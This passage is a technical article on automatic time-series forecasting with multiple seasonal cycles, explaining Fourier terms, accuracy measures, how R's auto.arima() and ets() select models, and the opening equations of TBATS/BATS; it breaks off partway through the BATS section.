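# Automatic forecasting procedures and multiple seasonality: auto-ARIMA, TBATS, Prophet and their successors

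## Seasonal cycles and the choices a forecaster has to make

Automatic forecasting procedures are programs that take the past values of a time series, choose a statistical model by a fixed rule, and produce forecasts without an analyst examining the series. Firms and public agencies use them when they have more series than their analysts can study individually. Well-known examples are auto.arima and TBATS, both functions in the *forecast* package for the R language, and Prophet, which was developed at Facebook. More recent alternatives include pretrained forecasting models, which are neural networks that learn from many series and then forecast a new one without being fitted to it. The older alternative is a hand-specified model, in which an analyst chooses the periods, cycle shapes, outside variables or orders (such as how many past values to include) for each series.

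Repeating cycles cause much of the difficulty. A region's hourly electricity demand, for example, rises each morning and falls each night, drops at weekends, and follows the heating and cooling of buildings over the year. The seasonal period of a cycle is the number of observations after which its pattern repeats, so the periods here are 24, 168 (24 × 7) and about 8,766 (24 × 365.25), as listed for hourly data in R-bloggers' *Seasonal periods* (2014). A series with two or more such cycles of different lengths has multiple seasonality. One day is 48 observations in half-hourly data and 96 in quarter-hourly data, so the period depends on the recording interval as well as the cycle. The textbook chapter *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles* therefore warns that a phrase like "daily seasonality" is ambiguous. The same chapter attributes much of the trouble to the age of the standard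 forecasting models, which date from a time when most series were monthly or quarterly, with periods of 12 or 4.

### Trend, cycles and remainder

Forecasters often begin by splitting a series into parts. The trend $T_t$ is the slow movement of the level, the seasonal component $S_t$ is the repeating pattern, and the remainder $R_t$ is whatever these two leave over. The parts add up in an additive decomposition and multiply in a multiplicative one:

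$$y_t = T_t + S_t + R_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad y_t = T_t \times S_t \times R_t.$$

Suppose demand averages 10,000 megawatts and the evening peak is 2,000 above that. If average demand grows to 12,000, an additive model keeps the peak 2,000 above the average, while a multiplicative model keeps the ratio and puts it 2,400 above. OTexts' *Time series components* recommends the multiplicative form when the seasonal swing grows in proportion to the level, as it commonly does in economic series. Taking logarithms turns a multiplicative model into an additive one, since $\log y_t = \log T_t + \log S_t + \log R_t$, so a program that can only add components can handle both. The Box–Cox transformation replaces $y$ with $(y^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$, or with $\log y$ when $\lambda = 0$. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) explain in *Forecasting* that values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 give models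 between the multiplicative and the additive.

For several cycles the additive form simply gains terms. Hyndman (2022), in *Decomposing time series with complex seasonality*, writes it as

$$y_t = T_t + \sum_{i=1}^{I} S_t^{(i)} + R_t,$$

with one seasonal component for each period, three of them for hourly demand.

Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that neither trend nor seasonality has a precise formal definition; in practice, each is some smoothed version of the series. If a forecaster has only eight months of hourly demand, a rise from January to August could be growth or the first part of a yearly cycle. The forecaster has to decide which to assume, because the data can't distinguish them.

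### Describing the shape of a cycle

The simplest way to describe a daily cycle is with one number for each hour. This takes 23 coefficients, because the model already has an overall level. Described the same way, the weekly cycle takes 167 coefficients and the yearly cycle more than 8,700, most of which would each be estimated from a handful of observations.

A Fourier series is usually much cheaper. It builds the pattern out of sine and cosine waves:

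$$S_t = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left[ a_j \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi j t}{m}\right) + b_j \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j t}{m}\right) \right],$$

where $m$ is the seasonal period. Each sine and cosine pair is a harmonic, and the whole set for one cycle makes up its Fourier terms. Every harmonic brings two coefficients, $a_j$ and $b_j$, so $N$ harmonics cost $2N$. With $m = 24$, the first harmonic is a single smooth wave per day, high at one time and low twelve hours later. The second completes two waves a day, which allows a morning peak and an evening peak. Further harmonics sharpen the corners. The limit is $N = m/2$. At that limit the last sine is zero at every whole hour, which leaves 23 coefficients, exactly as many as the hour-by-hour description needs. The textbook page *Some useful predictors* gives the monthly version of this equivalence: 11 Fourier terms yield the same forecasts as 11 monthly indicators.

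Using far fewer harmonics than the maximum reduces the number of coefficients. For half-hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, OTexts' *Complex seasonality* uses 10 harmonics for the day, 5 for the week and 3 for the year. These require 36 coefficients in all, whereas a separate value for every half hour of the year would require more than 17,000. However, a few harmonics produce a smooth curve that cannot follow a sudden jump, such as one that occurs when a tariff changes at eleven o'clock. They also save few coefficients for short cycles, such as the days of the week.

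### How several cycles can combine

Periods nest when a whole number of short cycles fits into the long one, as seven days fit into a week. Some of their Fourier terms can then be identical. The seventh harmonic of the weekly cycle completes seven waves in 168 hours, or one every 24 hours, so it is the same curve as the first harmonic of the daily cycle. No amount of data can divide an effect between two identical curves, so one of them has to be dropped. OTexts has a model of calls to a bank, recorded every five minutes on working days, with a daily period of 169 and a weekly period of 845. Its ten daily and five weekly harmonics would normally need 30 coefficients, but the model has 28 because the fifth weekly harmonic duplicates the first daily one.

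Some seasonal periods are not whole numbers. A year contains 365.25/7, or about 52.18, weeks, so a weekly series of petrol sales has no observation exactly one year before the latest. A method that stores one value per week of the year has to round the period to 52. Its seasonal pattern then slips by about a day and a quarter each year and is a full week out during the sixth year. Fourier terms avoid this because $m$ in the formula can be any positive number.

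A series can also follow two calendars at once. Where people observe Ramadan, mealtimes and working hours shift with an Islamic year of about 354 days, while school terms and the weather keep to the Gregorian one. Hourly demand there has one cycle of about 8,766 hours and another of about 8,505, and neither is a multiple of the other. Monthly paydays are a milder case, because the gap between them varies from 28 to 31 days. A Fourier series cannot reproduce a period of changing length exactly, according to *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025), which describes the forecasting system inside Google's BigQuery database. The fitted effect is damped or falls on the wrong date.

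Seasonal patterns also drift. As rooftop solar panels spread, they reduce midday demand a little more each year, so yesterday's daily curve is a much better guide to tomorrow's than the curve from ten years ago.

The last complication is seasonal interaction, where the shape of one cycle depends on the position in another. *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles* plots the ambulance records of a large British service hour by hour. Demand between midnight and five in the morning is higher on Saturdays and Sundays than on other days, and between seven in the evening and midnight it is higher on Fridays and Saturdays. Yet Sunday has the lowest total demand of the week. Adding a single "Sunday effect" to a fixed daily curve cannot produce this pattern, because it shifts every hour by the same amount. Electricity demand behaves similarly. *Forecasting intraday time series with multiple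 seasonal cycles* (Taylor and Snyder, 2012) examines half-hourly load series in which the daily patterns resemble one another "at least for the weekdays".

### Five choices

Anyone who forecasts such a series, by hand or by software, ends up with an answer to each of five questions.

1. Which periods exist? For hourly demand the calendar suggests 24, 168 and 8,766, but an analyst with 180 days of data may as well ignore the year, and one who forecasts temperature has no reason to expect a weekly cycle. Most classical methods need the list in advance, which *Forecasting with Multiple Seasonality* (2020) considers risky when the data show no clear seasonal pattern.
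2. How detailed is each shape? In a Fourier series this is the choice of $N$. Too few harmonics flatten the evening peak, and too many reproduce the accidents of past years.
3. May the shape change over time? Ordinary Fourier coefficients are fixed, so the pattern repeats unchanged for ever. OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression* regards this as a small disadvantage except in long series, on the grounds that seasonality is usually very stable. A shape that can change will follow solar panels, and it will also follow noise.
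4. Do the cycles interact? A daily curve plus a level for each day of the week costs 23 + 6 = 29 coefficients. A separate daily curve for every day of the week costs 167.
5. How does the trend continue? It can carry on at its latest slope, flatten out, or stay where it is. For tomorrow's demand the answer hardly matters. For demand three years from now it may matter more than the other four together.

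An automatic procedure settles all five choices for every series. It can estimate each one from the data, take it from the user, or have it built in as a default or a limit of the model. Procedures called "automatic" differ considerably in which of the five they estimate from the data.

### Two model families and a score for choosing among them

An ARIMA model differences the series, replacing each value with its change since the previous observation or since the same point in the previous cycle. It then forecasts the differenced series as a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. In the notation ARIMA($p,d,q$), $p$ is the number of past values, $d$ the number of times the series is differenced, and $q$ the number of past errors. A seasonal version adds a second set of terms at lags of one or more whole periods.

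Exponential smoothing, or ETS (error, trend, seasonal), keeps running estimates of the level, trend and seasonal values, and corrects them after each new observation. In its simplest form, the next forecast is $\hat{y}_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\hat{y}_t$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so the weight on an old observation shrinks by the same factor at every step. The seasonal version needs a starting value for each position in the cycle, which is easy for the 12 months of a year but very hard for the 168 hours of a week.

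Both families contain many models, and a program needs a rule for picking one. Fit to past data will not do, since an extra coefficient never makes the best attainable fit worse. An information criterion therefore charges for each parameter. Akaike's, the AIC, is

$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2k,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model assigns to the observed data, and $k$ is the number of estimated parameters. The program keeps the model with the lowest score. In short series the AIC favours models that are too large, and the AICc corrects for this:

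$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1},$$

with $n$ the number of observations. For a model with 15 parameters and five years of monthly data ($n = 60$), the correction adds about 11 to a penalty of 30. For the same model and one year of hourly data it adds about 0.05, which is nothing. The scores are comparable only between models of the same data on the same scale, so they cannot say whether to difference the series in the first place.

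A forecaster can also use the criterion to choose the number of harmonics. OTexts fits monthly Australian spending on eating out with one to six harmonics and finds the lowest AICc at five. It reports that the AICc tends to select too many terms when periods are long, and sets the bank model's ten daily and five weekly harmonics by judgement. Any procedure that leaves the second of the five choices to a score may have the same problem.

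### Measuring accuracy

A fair test withholds the end of the series from the model. The last observation the model may use is the forecast origin, and the number of steps ahead is the horizon. Results from a single origin depend heavily on luck. The software guide *Rolling Origin* notes that an outlier or a sudden level shift can make a poor model beat a better one. Rolling-origin evaluation makes forecasts from several past dates, using only the data available at each, and averages the errors. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), for example, uses three origins with a 28-day horizon and re-estimates the models at each one. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this design risks leakage, because test data at one origin become training data at the next, and a careless set-up lets later values into an earlier fit.

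The errors then need a summary. Write $e_h$ for the actual value minus the forecast $h$ steps after the origin, and $H$ for the number of steps. The root mean squared error is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_h^2}.$$

RMSE is in the units of the series, megawatts here, and one large miss weighs more than several small ones. An average of RMSEs over a large region and a small town would mostly measure the large region. The choice of measure also favours some models over others, because minimising squared errors leads to forecasts of the mean and minimising absolute errors leads to forecasts of the median. Hewamalage and colleagues object to studies that train only their own method to minimise absolute error and then score every method on it.

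Percentage errors remove the units. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages $100\,|e_h / y_h|$ over the test period, where $y_h$ is the actual value. It works reasonably well for the demand of a whole region, which never comes near zero, but a single zero in the test data makes it infinite or undefined. The textbook page *Evaluating forecast accuracy* adds that it makes no sense for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, whose zero is arbitrary. The "symmetric" version, sMAPE, divides the error by the average of the actual value and the forecast. Despite its name, it penalises under-forecasts more than over-forecasts of the same size. If actual demand is 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5% and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5%. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) rejects sMAPE partly because of this asymmetry and partly because minimising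 it can reward degenerate forecasts.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error as a way out. In its seasonal form,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|e_h|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t - y_{t-m}|}.$$

The denominator is the average error, over the $n$ past observations, of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one seasonal period earlier. The measure works with zeros and negative values, and is undefined only if the past data repeat exactly each period, which makes the denominator zero. A MASE of 0.5 means the errors were on average half as large as those of the seasonal naive forecast on the past data.

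MASE scales a model's errors by the past errors of the seasonal naive forecast, so a score below 1 does not prove that the model beat the naive forecast over the test period. If that period was easy to forecast, the naive forecast may itself score 0.8, and a model that scores 0.9 is less accurate. The score also depends on the choice of $m$ when a series has several cycles. Suppose a model of hourly demand misses by 300 megawatts on average, while demand typically differs by 600 from the same hour a day earlier and by 400 from the same hour a week earlier. The same forecasts then have a MASE of 0.5 with $m = 24$ and 0.75 with $m = 168$.

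## Auto-ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing: one declared season

Two functions in the R package *forecast*, auto.arima() and ets(), choose ARIMA and exponential smoothing models automatically. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) presents them as tools for businesses that may have to forecast more than a thousand product lines every month. A monthly sales series has one calendar cycle, the year. The user supplies its period, $m$, and the functions choose the rest of the model.

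### The seasonal ARIMA model

The full name of a seasonal ARIMA model is ARIMA$(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_m$. Its equation uses the backshift operator $B$, which moves a series back one step, so that $By_t = y_{t-1}$ and $B^m y_t = y_{t-m}$:

$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^m)^D(1-B)^d\,y_t = c + \Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B)\,\varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the random error at time $t$ and $c$ is a constant. The four Greek capitals and small letters with brackets are polynomials that hold the coefficients; for example, $\phi(B) = 1 - \phi_1 B - \dots - \phi_p B^p$. The six orders have these meanings and default ranges in auto.arima():

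| Order | Meaning | Default range | Method of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | number of recent values | 0 to 5 | AICc search |
| $d$ | number of differences from one observation to the next | 0 to 2 | KPSS test |
| $q$ | number of recent errors | 0 to 5 | AICc search |
| $P$ | number of values at lags $m, 2m, \dots$ | 0 to 2 | AICc search |
| $D$ | number of differences from one period to the next | 0 or 1 | seasonal strength |
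| $Q$ | number of errors at lags $m, 2m, \dots$ | 0 to 2 | AICc search |

Penn State's *4 Seasonal Models* gives the example of a shop that predicts this August's sales of cooling fans from last August's, which is what a model with $P = 1$ and $m = 12$ does. If $p = 1$ as well, the two polynomials multiply, and the equation (without a constant) becomes

$$y_t - \Phi y_{t-12} = \phi\,(y_{t-1} - \Phi y_{t-13}) + \varepsilon_t.$$

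The August forecast is $\Phi$ times last August's sales, plus a fraction $\phi$ of the amount by which this July's sales exceeded $\Phi$ times last July's.

The order $D$ determines whether the seasonal pattern persists in the forecasts. Suppose December is 100 units above average. A model with $D = 0$, $P = 1$ and $\Phi = 0.8$ forecasts next December at 80 above average and the following December at 64 above, so the pattern fades as the horizon grows. With $D = 1$, the model forecasts changes from the same month a year earlier, and the pattern continues at full size.

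### Choosing the differences

As AICc can't compare models with different amounts of differencing, the function fixes $d$ and $D$ before the search.

It begins with $D$. The code, by Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild, in *R/unitRoot.R*, splits the series into trend, seasonal component $S_t$ and remainder $R_t$, and computes the strength of the seasonal component:

$$F = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(S_t + R_t)}\right).$$

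If $F$ exceeds 0.64, the function sets $D = 1$. At that threshold the remainder accounts for 36% of the variance left after removing the trend. The threshold is purely empirical. According to the package's help page from the R Project, 0.64 minimised the MASE of auto.arima() forecasts on data from M3 and M4, two public forecasting competitions.

This is the third rule the function has used for $D$. The 2008 paper used the Canova–Hansen test, which checks whether the seasonal pattern changes enough over time to justify a difference. An older *auto.arima* help page by Hyndman instead lists the OCSB test, whose null hypothesis is that the series needs a seasonal difference. The function switched to seasonal strength in version 8.3, according to the R Project change log. The new rule measures how large the pattern is, whether or not it changes, so a strong and perfectly stable pattern now leads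 to $D = 1$.

The choice strongly affects the selected model. For the logarithm of monthly visitor arrivals in Australia, the 2008 text of *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* reports ARIMA$(1,1,1)(2,0,0)_{12}$ with drift. An updated version of the paper, run on a later release of the package, reports ARIMA$(1,0,1)(0,1,2)_{12}$ with drift for the same 240 months. The model thus changed from one with only an ordinary difference to one with only a seasonal difference.

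The function then chooses $d$ by applying the KPSS test to the series, after seasonal differencing if $D = 1$. Its null hypothesis is that the series is stationary, meaning that it fluctuates around a fixed level. If the test rejects this at the 5% level, the function differences the series once and tests again, up to a limit of two differences. Most tests of this kind have the opposite null hypothesis and so tend to lead to more differencing. Hyndman and Khandakar preferred KPSS because unnecessary differences harm forecasts and widen prediction intervals. Seasonal differencing first also often makes further differencing unnecessary, because it turns a straight-line trend of $b$ per month into a constant $12b$.

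### The stepwise search

With $d$ and $D$ fixed, the default limits still allow $6 \times 6 \times 3 \times 3 = 324$ combinations of $p$, $q$, $P$ and $Q$, or 648 models if each can have a constant or not. Fitting them all would take too long for a firm with a thousand series. The function begins with four:

- ARIMA$(2,d,2)(1,D,1)_m$
- ARIMA$(0,d,0)(0,D,0)_m$
- ARIMA$(1,d,0)(1,D,0)_m$
- ARIMA$(0,d,1)(0,D,1)_m$

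The four starting models include a constant if $d + D \le 1$. After one difference, a constant represents drift, a steady rise or fall per step. The current source code, Hyndman's *R/newarima2.R* (2026), adds a fifth starting model, which is the second model with its constant removed.

The model with the lowest AICc becomes the current model, and the function tries its neighbours, of which there are up to seventeen. A neighbour differs from the current model in one of these ways: one of the four orders moves up or down by 1 (eight models), $p$ and $q$ each move up or down by 1 (four), $P$ and $Q$ each move up or down by 1 (four), or the constant is added or removed (one). The function tries the seasonal changes first. The first neighbour with a lower AICc becomes the current model, even if another neighbour would have been better, and the search restarts from there. The search ends when no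 neighbour improves on the current model, or after 94 models.

The code excludes a model, by setting its AICc to infinity, if the estimation fails or if a root of its polynomials lies less than 1.01 from the origin. (At a distance of 1, the model is no longer stationary or its errors can no longer be recovered from the data.) The code also lowers the limits on the orders for short series, so that $p$ and $q$ cannot exceed a third of the number of observations $n$, and $P$ and $Q$ cannot exceed $n/(3m)$.

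To save time, the search also ranks models by an approximate AICc if a series has more than 150 observations or a period above 12. This AICc is computed from the sum of squared errors instead of the exact likelihood. The search then refits the best model using the exact likelihood. If that refit fails, it tries the model with the next lowest approximate AICc.

### A search through monthly chicken prices

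Cohen's *Forecasting Models* prints the full search for a series of 180 monthly chicken prices. The function chose $d = 1$ and $D = 0$. The largest starting model failed. With drift included, the AICc was 512.13 for ARIMA(0,1,0), 357.86 for ARIMA$(1,1,0)(1,0,0)_{12}$ and 399.01 for ARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,0,1)_{12}$. Removing the drift from ARIMA(0,1,0) raised its AICc to 521.47. The search therefore started from ARIMA$(1,1,0)(1,0,0)_{12}$ with drift, which had the lowest AICc.

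Dropping that model's seasonal term gave 380.53, adding a second one gave 361.17, and replacing it with a seasonal error term gave 361.73. None of these was an improvement. Then the function raised $p$ from 1 to 2, the score fell to 349.61, and the search moved. Each later improvement was smaller:

| Models tried so far | Current model (all with drift) | Approximate AICc |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ARIMA$(1,1,0)(1,0,0)_{12}$ | 357.86 |
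| 12 | ARIMA$(2,1,0)(1,0,0)_{12}$ | 349.61 |
| 16 | ARIMA$(2,1,0)(0,0,1)_{12}$ | 347.56 |
| 19 | ARIMA$(3,1,0)(0,0,1)_{12}$ | 346.81 |
| 27 | ARIMA$(2,1,1)(0,0,1)_{12}$ | 346.75 |

None of the next ten neighbouring models improved on the best one so far. The closest was that best model without drift, with an AICc of 347.28. The search stopped after 37 models, and an exact refit of the selected model gave an AICc of 351.50.

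The last move improved the score by only 0.05, while the approximate and exact scores of the winning model differ by 4.75, so an exact ranking could easily have put another model first. Nine of the 37 models failed, exactly those with both a seasonal value term and a seasonal error term. One possible reason is a seasonal coefficient close to 1, which would suggest that the series needed a seasonal difference after all.

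Cohen also fitted models by hand with $D = 1$. Four of them have AIC values between 314 and 318, compared with 351 for the automatic choice. The lower values don't show that the hand-specified models are better, because those models take an extra difference, and AIC values aren't comparable across different orders of differencing.

Forecasts for the last ten months allow a fairer comparison. The hand-specified ARIMA models had percentage errors (MAPE) of 2.1% to 2.7%, and the automatic one had 1.9%, even though it had no seasonal terms. When Cohen cut off the last ten months, the remaining data lost the label that set the period to 12, so auto.arima() searched only non-seasonal models. ARIMA(3,1,1) with drift had the best approximate score, but the exact refit of that model failed, so the function fell back on ARIMA(2,1,1) with drift, which Cohen then refitted without the drift. Ten forecasts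 from a single origin can't show that ignoring the season was an advantage. But auto.arima() clearly depends completely on the declared period, since it doesn't call findfrequency(), the package's separate function for estimating one.

### What the search can miss

A stepwise search can stop too early. Suppose a series needs $p = 3$, but $p = 2$ is slightly worse than $p = 1$ because the second lag adds nothing on its own. If no other neighbouring model scores better, the search stops at $p = 1$.

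Users can switch to an exhaustive search by setting stepwise=FALSE, and can also switch off the approximate scores. The help text in *R/newarima2.R* recommends both for anyone with only one series and some time to spare. By default, the exhaustive search covers only models in which $p + q + P + Q$ is at most 5, which is 96 of the 324 combinations. This excludes the first starting model of the stepwise search, whose orders of 2, 2, 1 and 1 add up to 6. Users who want to search all 324 combinations have to raise the limit as well.

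It is hard to say how often the shortcuts matter. The textbook page *8.9 Seasonal ARIMA models* uses quarterly retail trade in the euro area as an example, and states that the default search picks a model with a higher AICc than the exhaustive search finds. In the output printed next to that text, however, both searches select ARIMA$(0,1,3)(0,1,1)_4$ with an AICc of 68.4. The text is probably older than the output, since version 8.5 of the package improved the stepwise search.

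Even the model with the lowest possible AICc may not forecast best. Hyndman's *Automatic time series forecasting* (2006), written before the package had an automatic ARIMA function, proposed choosing the ARIMA model with the smallest errors in a rolling-origin evaluation. Refitting every candidate at every origin was infeasible, so the proposal relied on a faster, approximate update of the coefficients. The published procedure used an information criterion instead, and users still have to arrange their own test on withheld data.

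### Automatic exponential smoothing

The function ets() has fewer models to consider and fits every suitable one. Its best-known candidate is the additive Holt–Winters method, with level $\ell_t$, slope $b_t$ and seasonal value $s_t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_t &= \alpha(y_t - s_{t-m}) + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1})\\
b_t &= \beta^*(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta^*)\,b_{t-1}\\
s_t &= \gamma(y_t - \ell_{t-1} - b_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)\,s_{t-m}
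\end{aligned}$$

The forecast $h$ steps ahead is $\ell_t + h b_t$ plus the latest seasonal value for that position in the cycle. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how quickly the seasonal shape changes, and at $\gamma = 0$ the shape is fixed.

The other candidates vary three components. The trend can be absent, additive, additive and damped (so that it flattens out), multiplicative, or multiplicative and damped. The season can be absent, additive or multiplicative. The errors can be additive or multiplicative. This makes $5 \times 3 \times 2 = 30$ models, with names such as ETS(M,A,M) for multiplicative errors, additive trend and multiplicative season. By default, ets() now leaves out multiplicative trends, which reduces the list to 18. If the data contain zeros or negative values, only the six models with no multiplicative component remain.

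Many programs set the starting values of the level, slope and season with a rule of thumb. Hyndman and Khandakar instead estimate them by maximum likelihood together with $\alpha$, $\beta^*$ and $\gamma$, and report that this often makes the forecasts "substantially better". The $m$ seasonal values must add up to zero (or to $m$ in a multiplicative model), so only $m - 1$ of them are free. A Holt–Winters model therefore has three smoothing parameters and $m + 1$ free starting values, two for the level and slope and $m - 1$ for the season. The total is $m + 4$, or 16 for monthly data.

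All of these count towards the information criterion, which was AIC in the original procedure and has been AICc by default since version 5.0 of the package. Because it is based on the likelihood, the criterion can also distinguish between additive and multiplicative errors. These lead to different prediction intervals but the same point forecasts, so comparing forecast errors can't separate them.

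For the Australian visitor series, ets() selected ETS(M,A,M). The starting seasonal value for December is 1.38, so December arrivals were 38% above the level, and $\gamma$ is 0.19, which allows the pattern to change from year to year. For quarterly British car production, it selected ETS(A,N,A) with $\gamma = 0.0001$, so the seasonal pattern is effectively fixed. ets() estimates two of the five choices that any forecaster faces from the data: whether the seasonal shape may change and how the trend continues. It doesn't choose the level of detail, because every position in the cycle has its own value.

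The AICc values of ETS and ARIMA models are not comparable, so a user who runs both functions has to choose between their results by another method. Every ETS model without multiplicative components is equivalent to some ARIMA model, but those with multiplicative components have no ARIMA counterpart, and many ARIMA models have no ETS counterpart.

### Results on the M and M3 competitions

The early evidence for these procedures comes from the M competition of 1982, with 1,001 series, and the M3 competition of 2000, with 3,003. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000) applied automatic exponential smoothing to both collections. The method did particularly well when forecasting up to about six periods ahead. On seasonal series at these horizons, it beat every method entered in the competitions.

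The same work compared exponential smoothing with ARIMA models on the M3 data. Exponential smoothing was more accurate on the seasonal series and ARIMA on the annual ones. Hyndman and Khandakar say the seasonal result may be due to the uncertainty added by choosing among so many ARIMA models.

A later calculation applied the package's own functions to all 3,003 M3 series. The average MASE was 1.43 for ets(), 1.45 for auto.arima() and 1.40 for the simple average of their forecasts. The Theta method, which amounts to simple exponential smoothing with a drift term and was one of the best performers in the original competition, had 1.39. The commercial program Forecast Pro had 1.47, or 1.54 when restricted to ARIMA models. The automatic procedures were therefore about as accurate as the best entries, but choosing among dozens or hundreds of models gave no advantage over one simple method. If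 the package version was 8.3 or later, the comparison slightly overstates the accuracy of auto.arima(), because M3 data helped to set the function's threshold of 0.64.

None of this tested the procedures on series with several seasonal cycles. M3 consists of 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 other series. Monthly totals add up every hour and day of the month, so the daily and weekly cycles largely disappear. The year is the only calendar cycle left, and a procedure that accepts one seasonal period can handle it.

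### Hourly data and a single period

Suppose hourly electricity demand averages 10,000 megawatts on weekdays and 9,000 at weekends, with the same daily curve every day. A user declares $m = 24$, and auto.arima() sets $D = 1$ because the daily cycle is strong. The model then describes the change from the same hour a day earlier. This change is −1,000 megawatts throughout Saturday, zero on Sunday, +1,000 throughout Monday, and zero from Tuesday to Friday. Differencing has removed the daily cycle but left the weekly one.

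The model would need a term from the previous week, 168 hours back, to predict Saturday's drop, but the default limits allow lags of at most $5 + 2 \times 24 = 53$ hours. A lag of 48 hours helps somewhat, because Monday's rise comes two days after Saturday's drop. With only daily lags available, the best-fitting coefficient at 48 hours is −0.5. The model then predicts half of Monday's rise, none of Saturday's drop, and a fall of 500 megawatts on Wednesday that never happens. Its squared errors are still a quarter smaller than without the term, so the term will lower the AICc given enough data.

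Forecasts for the next hour are much less affected. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, the latest observations already reflect the lower demand, and the short lags carry it forward. The larger errors appear at horizons of a day or more, so a one-step-ahead test will hardly detect them.

Exponential smoothing with $m = 24$ has a similar difficulty. The level sinks over the weekend, and a forecast made on Sunday night carries the low level into Monday. If the weekend also has a different daily shape, part of that shape enters the seasonal values and distorts Monday's curve. The level and slope absorb the yearly cycle. This is harmless for tomorrow's forecast, but a model fitted while demand is rising in autumn may extend the rise into spring and beyond.

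Declaring $m = 168$ solves a good part of this. The two periods nest, so one weekly pattern of 168 hours contains the daily cycle, the weekend effect and any seasonal interaction between them. But the model now has only one observation per week for each position. A public holiday last Monday can lower the forecast for next Monday, and the six other weekday and weekend curves do nothing to correct it. The costs grow as well:

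| | $m = 24$ | $m = 168$ | $m = 8{,}766$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations lost to one seasonal difference | 24 | 168 | 8,766 |
| Observations auto.arima() needs before it considers that difference | 49 | 337 | 17,533 |
| Observations it needs before it allows $P$ or $Q$ above 0 | 72 | 504 | 26,298 |
| Parameters in a Holt–Winters model | 28 | 172 | 8,770 |
| Stored values in ARIMA$(1,0,1)(0,1,2)_m$ | 74 | 506 | 26,300 |

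An ARIMA model has no more coefficients at $m = 168$ than at $m = 24$, but fitting it takes more computation because of the increase in the last row. To compute the exact likelihood, the standard algorithm carries a list of past values and errors from one observation to the next, along with a square table of their variances and covariances. Lengthening the list from 74 entries to 506 makes that table about 47 times as large, and the program has to update the table at every hour of the series for each set of coefficients it tries. This is why the search uses approximate scores for any period above 12.

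In exponential smoothing, a longer season adds parameters. For hourly data, a weekly pattern needs 144 more seasonal values than a daily one, which adds 288 points to the AIC. With a year of data, reducing the squared errors by about 3% would offset this penalty, so it is not a serious obstacle. Software limits are more serious. The ets() function accepts seasonal periods only up to 24; for longer periods it issues a warning and fits a model without a season. R's basic ARIMA function, which auto.arima() uses, does not allow terms for past values or errors at lags above 350. A weekly cycle in hourly data fits within this limit, but a yearly cycle in daily or hourly data can enter the model only through the seasonal difference.

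The package lets a user declare several periods in a class of series called msts, and the TBATS function can use all of them. But auto.arima() takes only one period from such a series, by default the longest, and rounds it to a whole number. Hyndman and colleagues' code for choosing $D$ computes a separate seasonal strength for every declared period, but it takes any seasonal difference at that one lag.

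For a series with declared periods of 24 and 168, auto.arima() therefore uses only 168, and ets() drops the season altogether. If the user also declares the yearly period of 8,766, auto.arima() sets $m = 8{,}766$. Two years of hourly data (17,520 observations) are then too short for a seasonal difference or any seasonal terms, so the function searches only non-seasonal models, which leave out the daily and weekly cycles too. An analyst can supply the missing cycles as Fourier terms among the outside variables, but has to decide how many harmonics each needs.

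## TBATS: selecting the detail of several cycles automatically

TBATS is an exponential smoothing model that handles several seasonal periods at once and selects the number of harmonics for each. *Forecasting time series with complex seasonal patterns using exponential smoothing* (De Livera and Hyndman, 2009) introduced it for series that existing models could not handle, such as those with fractional periods or two calendars. De Livera, Hyndman and Snyder published the final version in 2011. The name stands for trigonometric seasonality, Box–Cox transformation, ARMA errors, trend and seasonal components. BATS is the same model without the trigonometric seasonality.

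### BATS: one stored value for every position

BATS extends the additive Holt–Winters method to any number of cycles. It also extends double seasonal Holt–Winters, an earlier method for half-hourly electricity demand. With $M$ cycles of periods $m_1, \dots, m_M$, its equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
y_t^{(\lambda)} &= \ell_{t-1} + \phi b_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} s^{(i)}_{t-m_i} + d_t\\
\ell_t &= \ell_{t-1} + \phi b_{t-1} + \alpha d_t\\
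b_t &= \phi b_{t-1} + \beta d_t\\
s^{(i)}_t &= s^{(i)}_{t-m_i} + \gamma_i d_t
\end{aligned}$$

Here $y_t^{(\lambda)}$ is the observation after a Box–Cox transformation, $\ell_t$ the level, $b_t$ the slope and $s^{(i)}_t$ the seasonal value of cycle $i$. The parameter $\phi$ damps the trend. If the slope is 10 megawatts per hour and $\phi = 0.9$, the trend adds 9 megawatts in the next hour, 8.1 in the one after, and never more than 90 in total. With $\phi = 1$, the trend adds 10 megawatts every hour without limit.

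The term $d_t$ is the part of the observation that the level, slope and seasonal values did not predict. In ordinary exponential smoothing it is pure noise. But if demand is unexpectedly high at six in the evening, it will probably be somewhat high at seven as well, so BATS gives $d_t$ an ARMA model (an ARIMA model without differencing):

$$d_t = \sum_{r=1}^{p} \rho_r d_{t-r} + \sum_{r=1}^{q} \theta_r \varepsilon_{t-r} + \varepsilon_t.$$

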